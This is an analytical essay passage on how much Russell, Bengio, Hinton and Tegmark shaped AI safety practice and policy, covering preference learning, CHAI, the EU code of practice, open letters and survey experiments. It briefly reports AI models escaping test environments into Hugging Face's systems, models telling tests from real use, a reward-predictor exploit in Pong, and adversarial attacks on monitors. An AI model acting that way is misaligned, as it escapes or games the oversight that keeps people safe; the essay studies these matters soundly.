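In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person scores a program's actions and the program learns to predict the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first approaches similar to the modern one. Riad Akrour and colleagues later had people compare whole performances instead of scoring them. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of shorter segments, but tested the idea only on simulated people. Fern also worked on the 2014 digital assistant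 that anticipated part of the assistance game.

The modern method dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues made such comparisons work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Two of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and none gave a Berkeley affiliation. Their procedure was much like the one Ouyang's team at OpenAI later used on language models, except that people compared one- or two-second video clips instead of written answers. People could also call a tie or decline to compare two clips. A network called the reward predictor learned from their choices, and people kept making new comparisons as the program trained.

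If the predictor gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%. The formula works like the Elo ratings that Tegmark's group used, but compares clips instead of players.

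With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, even though the program never saw the true score. It also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill for which nobody had a formula. It did less well at Atari games and never got past the first level of Q*bert. When the predictor learned only from comparisons collected at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so it kept up the same rally forever.

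Christiano and colleagues said that they followed "the same basic approach" as Akrour's team and that their way of collecting comparisons was closely based on Wilson's. They cited the assistance game in one short paragraph, noting that their method could also be seen as a special case of it in which the person can only state preferences. They were classifying a method that they had already traced to other people.

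Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system lacked the feature Russell cares about most, because its uncertainty gave it no reason to let anyone stop it. They usually trained three reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most, but the program then maximised the average of the three predictions. Suppose, as an invented example, that two predictors value an action at +5 and the third at −7. The average is +1, so the program acts. A machine in the off-switch game that assigned equal probability to all three values would wait for a person's decision, because a veto in the bad case would raise the expected value to about 3.3.

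Christiano and colleagues also cited Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, but considered the method unsuitable for behaviour that people can't demonstrate. They cited his 2016 article in *Scientific American* for the worry that a machine's objectives might not match human values. So they used a popular article to help explain why the problem mattered, and credited the theory mainly as a way to describe the solution.

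Developers therefore cited CHAI's work here, but the case that they depended on it is weak. The centre had been open for only ten months, and the method had other, older sources. CHAI's later work on how human ratings can reward hidden faults may be more useful to the companies, since it identifies a flaw in a method they already rely on.

The companies' research priorities give little sign that CHAI's larger aim caught on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, and only two were about safety by design, the category closest to Russell's "provably beneficial systems", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. The survey couldn't include unpublished work, and it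 ended more than two years ago.

### After the Go attacks

The attacks on the Go program KataGo changed practice more clearly than anything else from CHAI, but not at a frontier developer. KataGo's developers adopted the work by adding examples of the losing ring to the program's training. This change probably depended on the attacks, since the developers could hardly have trained against a weakness that nobody had noticed.

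There is much less evidence of influence at the companies that worry Russell. Michael Dennis, one of the eleven people who worked on the attacks, went to DeepMind, so at least one person there knew the result well. In 2023, Russell presented the attacks as a vivid example of weaknesses found in every kind of deep learning system, including language models. A frontier developer that took this seriously could train an attacker against a fixed copy of one of its own monitoring models before relying on the monitor. A safety framework that required this test and cited the Go games would be strong evidence of influence.

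Delaney and colleagues found ten company papers on robustness, the study of how systems cope with unusual or hostile inputs. The companies were working on the general problem, but a count of papers by topic doesn't show where they got their ideas. Companies also have a good reason to keep some of this research private, because attackers could use it to get round their defences. The Go result may have influenced undisclosed tests, but CHAI shouldn't get credit for that until someone describes such a test.

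### A guardrail with no users yet

Scientist AI can't have changed how companies train or monitor their models, because LawZero hasn't finished a product for them to use. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In December, LawZero's home page listed donors, two governments and NVIDIA as supporters, but no company that was testing or using the system. The computing NVIDIA donated helps LawZero build Scientist AI but doesn't commit any frontier developer to using it.

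According to Fortune (2026), Bengio has spoken with leaders across the major AI companies, and many share his concerns. But he says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything good with AI. Agreement in a meeting is even weaker evidence of changed practice than a citation, because others cannot check it.

LawZero's own caution may partly explain its lack of partners. Bengio told Fortune that LawZero's board would help it make difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share its methods, because he doesn't want the methods to become "a tool of domination". LawZero might therefore turn down a company that wanted to help.

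The cost could also deter companies. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company would then need a second model about as capable as its first, and a better guardrail whenever its agents improved.

### Ideas without access to the largest models

Academics can rarely train the largest models or inspect their internals. A company could reasonably ignore a method that has worked only on toy problems, since many methods fail at larger scale. The usual reply is that companies can still adopt academics' ideas and run the expensive tests themselves.

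Training on human preferences supports the reply. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage, which any university laboratory could have afforded. Five years later OpenAI was using the method on models with billions of parameters. But the people who ran the experiments already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where colleagues could take the idea further, and that probably mattered more than their equipment.

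The Go attacks show how much access can help. KataGo is free to download, so the team could play as many games as it liked against the real system. Nobody could dismiss the result as a toy problem, and the developers responded to it. Interpretability may offer academics a similar opportunity. Delaney and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the largest models, and Tegmark's group did its work on maps with models released by Meta.

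The objection is much harder to answer for Scientist AI, because its safety theorem covers only models trained from scratch, which for now means small ones. A small model might behave perfectly only because it isn't capable enough to misbehave. Companies could fairly say they need to see a large one, which LawZero can't build without funding from them or a government.

Working inside a company doesn't guarantee adoption either. Aaronson worked at OpenAI, which built his watermark but left it unused, partly because it feared losing customers. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues note that preference training began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful to users. In these few cases, whether a method improved the product seems to have mattered at least as much as who tested it and what they tested it on. Developers may therefore be less likely to adopt a safety method that only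 adds cost, unless a government requires it.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to such a requirement. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, from the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies.

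Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, in four working groups, with comments from hundreds of participants. Bengio chaired the third group, on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has three measures under that heading. The final code gives no separate credit for them, but their subjects reappear in its chapter on safety and security:

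| Measure in the first draft | Closest match in the final chapter |
|---|---|
| Mitigations | Commitments 5 and 6, on safety and security mitigations |
| Safety and security reports | Commitment 7, on reporting to the EU's AI Office |
| Development and deployment decisions | Commitment 4, on whether a risk is acceptable |

Bengio can't be credited with the whole of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which names three working groups as its source, including his. The first draft lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for those groups, so dividing the credit equally would give him a ninth. That may be too little given his reputation, or too much if his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar, did most of the writing.

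A company that follows the chapter must write a safety framework that divides each risk into levels and lists the protections needed at each level. For the risks it divides this way, it must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. Before releasing a model in the EU, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. The drafters expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

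Most of the major AI companies signed the EU's code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

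Signing the code is a fairly strong form of attribution, since a company accepts a text that Bengio helped to write as a guide to its own conduct, but it doesn't show that the company behaves differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the first draft appeared in November 2024, so they were already doing part of what the code centrally requires. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to put some measures into effect, such as those on cybersecurity.

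The code shows some signs of practical use. Its signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it. The taskforce's third meeting covered forecasting when models will reach higher levels of risk and recognising harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. METR (2025), the independent evaluator, published an example safety framework that any company may copy, drawn mainly from the code's safety and security chapter. A developer without a framework could therefore adopt much of the code's text quickly, though following it would take longer.

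To find out whether the code changed anything, someone could compare each company's safety framework from before July 2025 with its later versions. The forecasts of when models will reach the next level of risk would be especially useful to compare, because they are specific and a company might not publish them voluntarily. Meta did not sign the code, so if it made the same changes, the Act itself or ordinary competition would be a likelier cause. Even if the code did lead companies to add promises to their frameworks, those promises would show a change in practice only if a company delayed or altered a model because of them.

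Russell also tried to influence the AI Act. His centre claimed in 2023 that he had been "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, classed as high-risk. The Act was still under negotiation then, and the final list of high-risk uses has no entry for recommender systems. That classification would also have concerned social media more than catastrophic risk.

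Bengio doesn't seem to think the code solved the problem. In his October 2026 letter to company researchers, fifteen months after the code was published, he said he didn't think governments were on track to regulate AI sufficiently in time.

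## How much attention did they attract, and what did it lead to?

Bengio and Russell wanted to persuade governments and the public as well as companies, and Hinton left Google mainly so that people would hear him. Russell's centre, CHAI, kept the best records of its outreach. From May 2022 to April 2023, its student researchers published 32 papers and four of the students finished doctorates, while Russell gave talks or appeared in the media "hundreds" of times.

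### One year at CHAI

The centre's May 2023 report lists 37 media items for Russell, 28 of them dated up to the end of April. Russell calls the list a selection. It mixes essays he wrote, long podcasts and news articles that quote him. One interview can appear several times. For example, the list has his 30 April 2023 interview with Sophy Ridge on Sky, as well as a Sky News article and a Daily Express article from the same day. Only one of the 28 titles is about a particular research result, the Financial Times story on the Go attacks.

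The dates are more informative than the total:

| Period | Listed items | Items per month |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 2022 | 5 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 to 29 March 2023 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 30 March to 30 April 2023 | 14 | about 13 |
| May 2023 | 9 | 9 |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In late March 2023, Russell signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models. His listed appearances roughly tripled after ChatGPT, then rose almost sixfold after the letter, and several of the April titles mention it. The second increase can't all be attributed to the letter, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier and whoever compiled the list may have remembered recent interviews better. Even so, signing the letter seems to have brought Russell more press than any paper he published that year.

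The same report lists 31 entries for Russell's dealings with governments and international bodies, 22 of them dated before the end of April. It also lists four standing roles, including co-chair of an expert group on the future of AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The British Foreign Office consulted him about existential risk in January 2023, and he went to 10 Downing Street in March. Seven of the 31 entries concern autonomous weapons, which he has campaigned against separately.

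The report's opening summary describes slightly more senior contacts than its list does. The summary names Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the members of Congress Russell had engaged with, but the dated entry is for a meeting with Schumer's staff. Representative Bill Foster is the only member of Congress listed without the word "staff".

None of this settles whether the papers or the appearances mattered more. If, to use invented numbers, Russell made 300 appearances at three hours each and each student paper took 500 hours, the appearances took 900 hours in total and the papers took 16,000. There would be far more appearances than papers, but the papers would have taken far more work. Neither comparison measures what followed, because one meeting could change a law even if 300 interviews changed nothing.

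The students wrote the 32 papers and Russell gave the talks, so the two columns also describe different people. Russell published 12 works of his own that year, so publicity may have slowed his research but didn't stop it. Some of CHAI's work belongs in both columns. In October 2022, for example, it held its first government-funded workshop, where 51 researchers, company scientists and officials worked on a research agenda for provably safe AI.

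### Russell's book

*Human Compatible*, published in 2019, made the case for assistance games to general readers. The argument has lost some of its conditions as it has spread. *What is the Center for Human Compatible AI (CHAI)?*, a short guide for newcomers, explains that because a machine designed this way is uncertain, "it will defer to humans and be corrigible". CHAI's own researchers had found that this depends on the machine being uncertain in the right way and on people rarely making mistakes. A newcomer who read only the guide would think the problem was closer to being solved than Russell's centre does.

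Bengio is only one reader, but he is the book's best-documented one. He was unusually well placed to understand its warning, yet it took ChatGPT to move him.

### Letters, a resignation and a paper

The main public acts since 2023 were:

| Date | Act | Organiser | Scientists involved | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Pause the largest training runs for six months |
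| May 2023 | Resignation from Google | Hinton | Hinton | None |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| September 2025 | Call for "red lines" | CHAI and two nonprofits | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Agree international limits by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
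| September 2026 | Paper on an "intelligence explosion" | University of Cambridge programme | Hinton, Bengio | Prepare for AI that automates AI research |
| October 2026 | Containment letter | Academics in AI and security | Hinton, Bengio | Create a body to record escapes from test environments |

Hinton and Bengio mostly lent their names to other people's campaigns, while Tegmark did much more of the organising through the Future of Life Institute. The October 2026 letter drew more than 400 signatures, and the University of Toronto professor David Lie said "we drafted this letter" after talking to people in AI and security. But the headline of Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, leads with the two laureates. Kyunghyun Cho had complained about this focus on famous names in 2023. Lie and his colleagues may not have minded,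 since those names probably got their letter into the news.

Company leaders have signed selectively. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of all the major AI companies signed the extinction statement, which asked for no restrictions. Only Elon Musk signed the pause letter, and by October 2025 none had signed the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. They continued to build their products after agreeing that these might cause human extinction, and no frontier developer announced a six-month pause.

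The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* now has 71,390 signatures by the institute's count, including 5,000 from a separate petition. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, so it reached well beyond computer science. The statement calls for a "prohibition", but Russell, one of its supporters, said in the institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

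The institute published a poll with the statement, and Tegmark summed it up by saying that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. According to Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's 95% seems to be everyone else, which would include people with no opinion, so he overstated the opposition. A clear majority, 64%, thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

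Hinton's resignation attracted publicity without a petition. The New York Times broke the story, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) later used the article as test material in a survey. In the article, Hinton's immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet, followed by the effect on jobs and then the threat to humanity. His warning was therefore partly about near-term harms, although it left out the discrimination and abuse that Margaret Mitchell accused him of skipping over.

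He was still making news more than three years later. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported his answer to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who had attacked his predictions. NVIDIA had donated computing power to LawZero that July.

The September 2026 paper comes closest to research. More than 20 people wrote it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper uses Anthropic's figures to argue that AI could soon speed up its own development. By those figures, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper also tentatively extrapolates that AI could carry out months-long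 research projects by mid-2028, which readers can later check. But much of its evidence comes from a single company's account of itself.

Letters have also become common. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that in July 2026 alone, economists called for stronger regulation, NVIDIA and other companies defended open models, Hassabis proposed a standards body, and staff at frontier companies asked for ways to slow AI development. A policy researcher who had talked to the staff who signed told Fortune (2026) that many of them didn't want a pause. A laureate's signature drew more attention in 2023, when fewer people were making public appeals.

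### Did the access change any policy?

CHAI's claim about Russell, recommender systems and the EU's AI Act is a good test because it involves a specific result. The claim had some basis. CHAI reported several calls with members of the European Parliament and European Commission negotiators, and the version of the Act that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list. But the entry was removed in negotiations with the member states, so even if Russell persuaded the Parliament, the change lasted only about six months.

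CHAI made a similar claim about the US Supreme Court. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief arguing that the law should judge platforms by whether they contributed to harm, not by the type of algorithm they use. Participants cited the brief in oral argument, which doesn't happen to most briefs. CHAI wrote that the Court "ultimately agreed" on how not to regulate such systems, but the justices declined to decide how the law on platforms' liability applied to recommendations. The case also had little to do with catastrophic risk.

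In July 2023, Russell testified at a Senate hearing on principles for regulating AI. CHAI published his opening statement, which was about how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. The hearing put the problem of control on the official record. This shows that Russell had access to lawmakers, but not that his testimony had any effect.

It is easy to give the October 2026 letter too much credit. Its signatories wanted an international body to track containment failures, but Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed a "technology stability board" with a similar role about two weeks before the letter came out. He and the scientists were more likely all reacting to the summer's break-ins by AI models that had escaped from tests.

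There is a better case that the warnings of 2023 led to something. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss large risks, notes that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament that year. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced a summit on AI safety. It had surely begun planning before the statement appeared, and ChatGPT had alarmed ministers independently of the scientists' warnings. But the scientists had been telling officials for months that loss of control was a serious subject, and the summit included it on its agenda. The governments that met at Bletchley Park that November asked for a scientific report, with Bengio in charge.

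### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they made the second edition:

1. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads, summarised evidence published before December 2025.
2. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
3. Three groups reviewed the combined draft. They were a panel nominated by governments and international bodies, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Hinton and Russell were among the advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies.
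4. The writers decided which comments to accept.

The last step gives the scientists more freedom than their counterparts on the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In return, the AI report does not bind any government or make policy recommendations.

Its conclusions are more cautious than Bengio's speeches. The 2026 edition found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, and that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often, which makes tests less trustworthy. The edition found no effect yet on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand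 for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

The report Bengio chaired concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, the risk that worries him most, though they were improving in relevant areas. A chair who only wanted attention would probably not have approved that conclusion. The contributors also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for doubting predictions of imminent superhuman AI, and conclusions shared by people who disagree this much deserve more weight.

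The document goes out of date quickly, however. In the summer after it appeared, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A minister who had read only the February edition would have been poorly prepared for this, although it wasn't a permanent loss of control.

Governments read and circulate the report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings for Australians and credits the country's contributors. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presented it as a basis for discussion at India's AI summit that month. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, also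 cites it. This is good evidence that the report is used, but none of it shows that the report changed a government's decision.

The United States, home to most frontier developers, backed the first edition of the report but declined to back the 2026 edition, although it commented on drafts. The report doesn't depend on American support, but Bengio said that the wider the consensus around the world, the better.

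Bengio's report also has a rival, or perhaps a successor, in the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The panel's first report informed a July 2026 meeting in Geneva of all 193 member states, according to Brookings. Bengio's team narrowed the second edition of its own report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

The report is a synthesis, but the 2026 edition contains some new research. The Forecasting Research Institute helped develop forecasts for it, and the OECD supplied four scenarios for AI in 2030. The forecasts pass the first test of a substantive result because they could turn out to be wrong. The forecasters deserve most of the credit for them, while Bengio's contribution was to get more than 100 experts and dozens of governments to work on one text. His fame probably helped with that more than a mathematical result would have.

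### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first discussed. Bengio's team says this is because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier of AI and other bodies cover the rest. Critics who feared that existential warnings would draw attention away from present harms could see the change as an example.

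Critics of the warnings had made their case in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", and a Washington Post article whose sources accused people who worried about it of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe. The essay replies that, in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so calling the danger hypothetical isn't enough to dismiss it. That is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are silly, but it doesn't address the claim that they crowd out other subjects.

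Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing wouldn't differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

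The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the number of effects the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
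| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most ratings of present harms rose slightly or didn't change, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

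The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and which a critic could fairly cite. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check earlier results, with 4,800 people instead of 3,000, and the drop didn't reappear. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so one result this close to significance in the wrong direction isn't surprising.

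The critics could better reply that they were mainly worried about competition for attention and money, not survey ratings. This competition is what Cho meant by sucking the air out of the room. Someone filling in a survey can give every danger a ten, but a newspaper has one front page, a minister has a few free hours, and a grantmaker can spend each dollar only once. The experiments rule out a large, consistent effect on what readers worry about just after seeing some headlines, but they provide little evidence about this competition. Measuring it would require tracking coverage, hearings and grants on both kinds of risk over several years.

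The scientists' allies have sometimes called for action on both the present harms and the future threats of AI. In October 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies to address both.

### Do expert warnings change people's minds?

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that in the few surveys that repeated their questions, public concern about AI's risks seemed to have grown. But people could also try ChatGPT for themselves over the same period, so comparing a poll from before 2023 with one from after it can't separate the effects of the product, the letters and Hinton's resignation.

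Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are more useful because they randomly assigned who saw the warnings. Reading five headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and wasn't significant after adjustment. So warnings can change opinion a little, at least for a few minutes. The experiments compared different messages but didn't vary who delivered them, so they can't show whether Hinton's name would have made a difference.

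The limited evidence on that point is discouraging for famous scientists. In an online test that presented written arguments about AI risk to about 500 people, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising their estimates of the danger. This result weakens the case for campaigns built on lists of eminent signatories, though reading that experts are worried is much less vivid than watching one say so on television.

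The subject of the warnings may also be a handicap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they had a practical interest in what works. Campaigners have since widened their alliances. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation as supporters alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

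A longer and more personal argument seems to change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two researchers at MIRI. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

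The participants had chosen to attend an evening about the end of the world, and there was no control group. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a warning works best on people who haven't heard the arguments. If so, the scientists' interviews in 2023 may have changed more minds than the same interviews would today. An experiment could test how much their fame matters by showing people the same warning, signed by Hinton for half of them and by an unknown professor for the rest.

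## How much would have happened without them?

An experiment could show whether Hinton's name makes a warning more persuasive, but no experiment can show how the field would have developed without Russell's centre. To judge what the famous scientists added, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

A scientist's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the move:

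contribution = Y(with the move) − Y(without the move)

An institute's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, measured in safety papers, trained researchers or anything else worth counting. There are records of what happened, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the institute.

Often a scientist's contribution is to make an idea available sooner. If somebody else would have had the same idea three years later, the contribution is three years in which people could use it. Those years would matter a good deal if Bengio was right in 2023 to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. The assistance game may be an idea that somebody else would have had, since Alan Fern's group had published a closely related one in 2014. One researcher who discussed the 2016–2020 bibliography of safety papers doubted that most of its CHAI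 and DeepMind papers were irreplaceable in this sense, but thought they were great papers and that this was an unreasonable standard. That is fair to the people who wrote them, but a donor still needs to know whether the work would have happened anyway.

### The jump in 2024

The simplest estimate compares the years before and after a scientist's move into AI risk. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Hinton resigned and Bengio changed direction in 2023, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the increase.

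If safety papers' share had stayed at 1.5%, the 2024 conferences would have had about 136 of them instead of 370. But the share had already grown by a factor of about 1.6 from 2022 to 2023. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 2.4%, or about 216 papers, leaving about 154 to attribute to all new causes combined.

Too much changed at around the same time for anyone to divide the 154 among possible causes. ChatGPT came out only a few months before the scientists' warnings of spring 2023. In July Meta released Llama-2, a capable model that university researchers could download and study from the inside. In December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman systems. Most of the research for the 2023 conferences probably began before these events, and most of the research for the 2024 conferences came after them, so no one can separate their effects by date.

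The causes also depended on each other. ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, so part of whatever his warnings achieved is due to ChatGPT. Some researchers may have switched to safety only because they had both used ChatGPT and heard a Turing Award winner take the danger seriously. If so, all of their safety work depended on each cause, and the shares credited to the causes would add up to more than 100%.

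An old forecast partly avoids this problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 technical staff work at organisations devoted to AI safety. A model fitted to the 2022 data, before the scientists' warnings, predicted 484 for 2025. The difference of 120 is a rough measure of the effect of everything the model left out, including ChatGPT, new money and the warnings. It probably also includes staff at some organisations that the 2022 list had missed.

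By this measure, most of the technical growth was already under way before Hinton left Google. It had sped up around 2020, and more than half of the groups on the list began before 2023. Staff numbers in policy and advocacy seem to have risen faster from about 2023, which fits better with an effect of the warnings. This timing doesn't count against Russell's influence, because his centre, CHAI, opened in 2016 and may have contributed to the early growth. The estimates are rough. The list gives CHAI 10 technical staff, but someone who works there put the number at about 18.

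### Newcomers with no known connection

About 85% of the growth in safety papers at conferences between 2019 and 2026 came from people with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Papers without a link therefore made up about 800 of the 945 additional papers.

The arrival of so many newcomers with no ties to CHAI or Mila could mean that the famous scientists were irrelevant. Chatbots gave thousands of researchers new problems, such as how to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb, which they would have worked on regardless of what Hinton said. Or the scientists may have made the subject respectable, so that a doctoral student in a department with no safety group could propose a thesis on deceptive AI without seeming eccentric. In that case, the newcomers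 would be a sign of success, and close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016.

Differences between countries are weak evidence that safety research would have grown without these scientists. According to ETO, the number of safety articles with an author in the United States grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139% for Germany and 365% for China, where none of these scientists works. But Chinese research on AI of every kind was growing quickly, ETO's definition of safety is very broad, and news of Hinton's resignation reached China too.

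Asking the newcomers would help more. If respectability mattered, many should remember being interested in the subject earlier but thinking it unwise to pursue. Otherwise, most should say they had never thought about it until there were chatbots to study.

### What usually happens to the scientist's own work

Economists have studied what happens when scientists change subject, win a major prize or die. Unlike the story of Bengio and Russell, these studies have a comparison group.

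*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. The score is 0 if the mix is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. Across millions of papers, those further from the author's earlier work did worse. About 7% of the closest papers were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with about 2% of the furthest.

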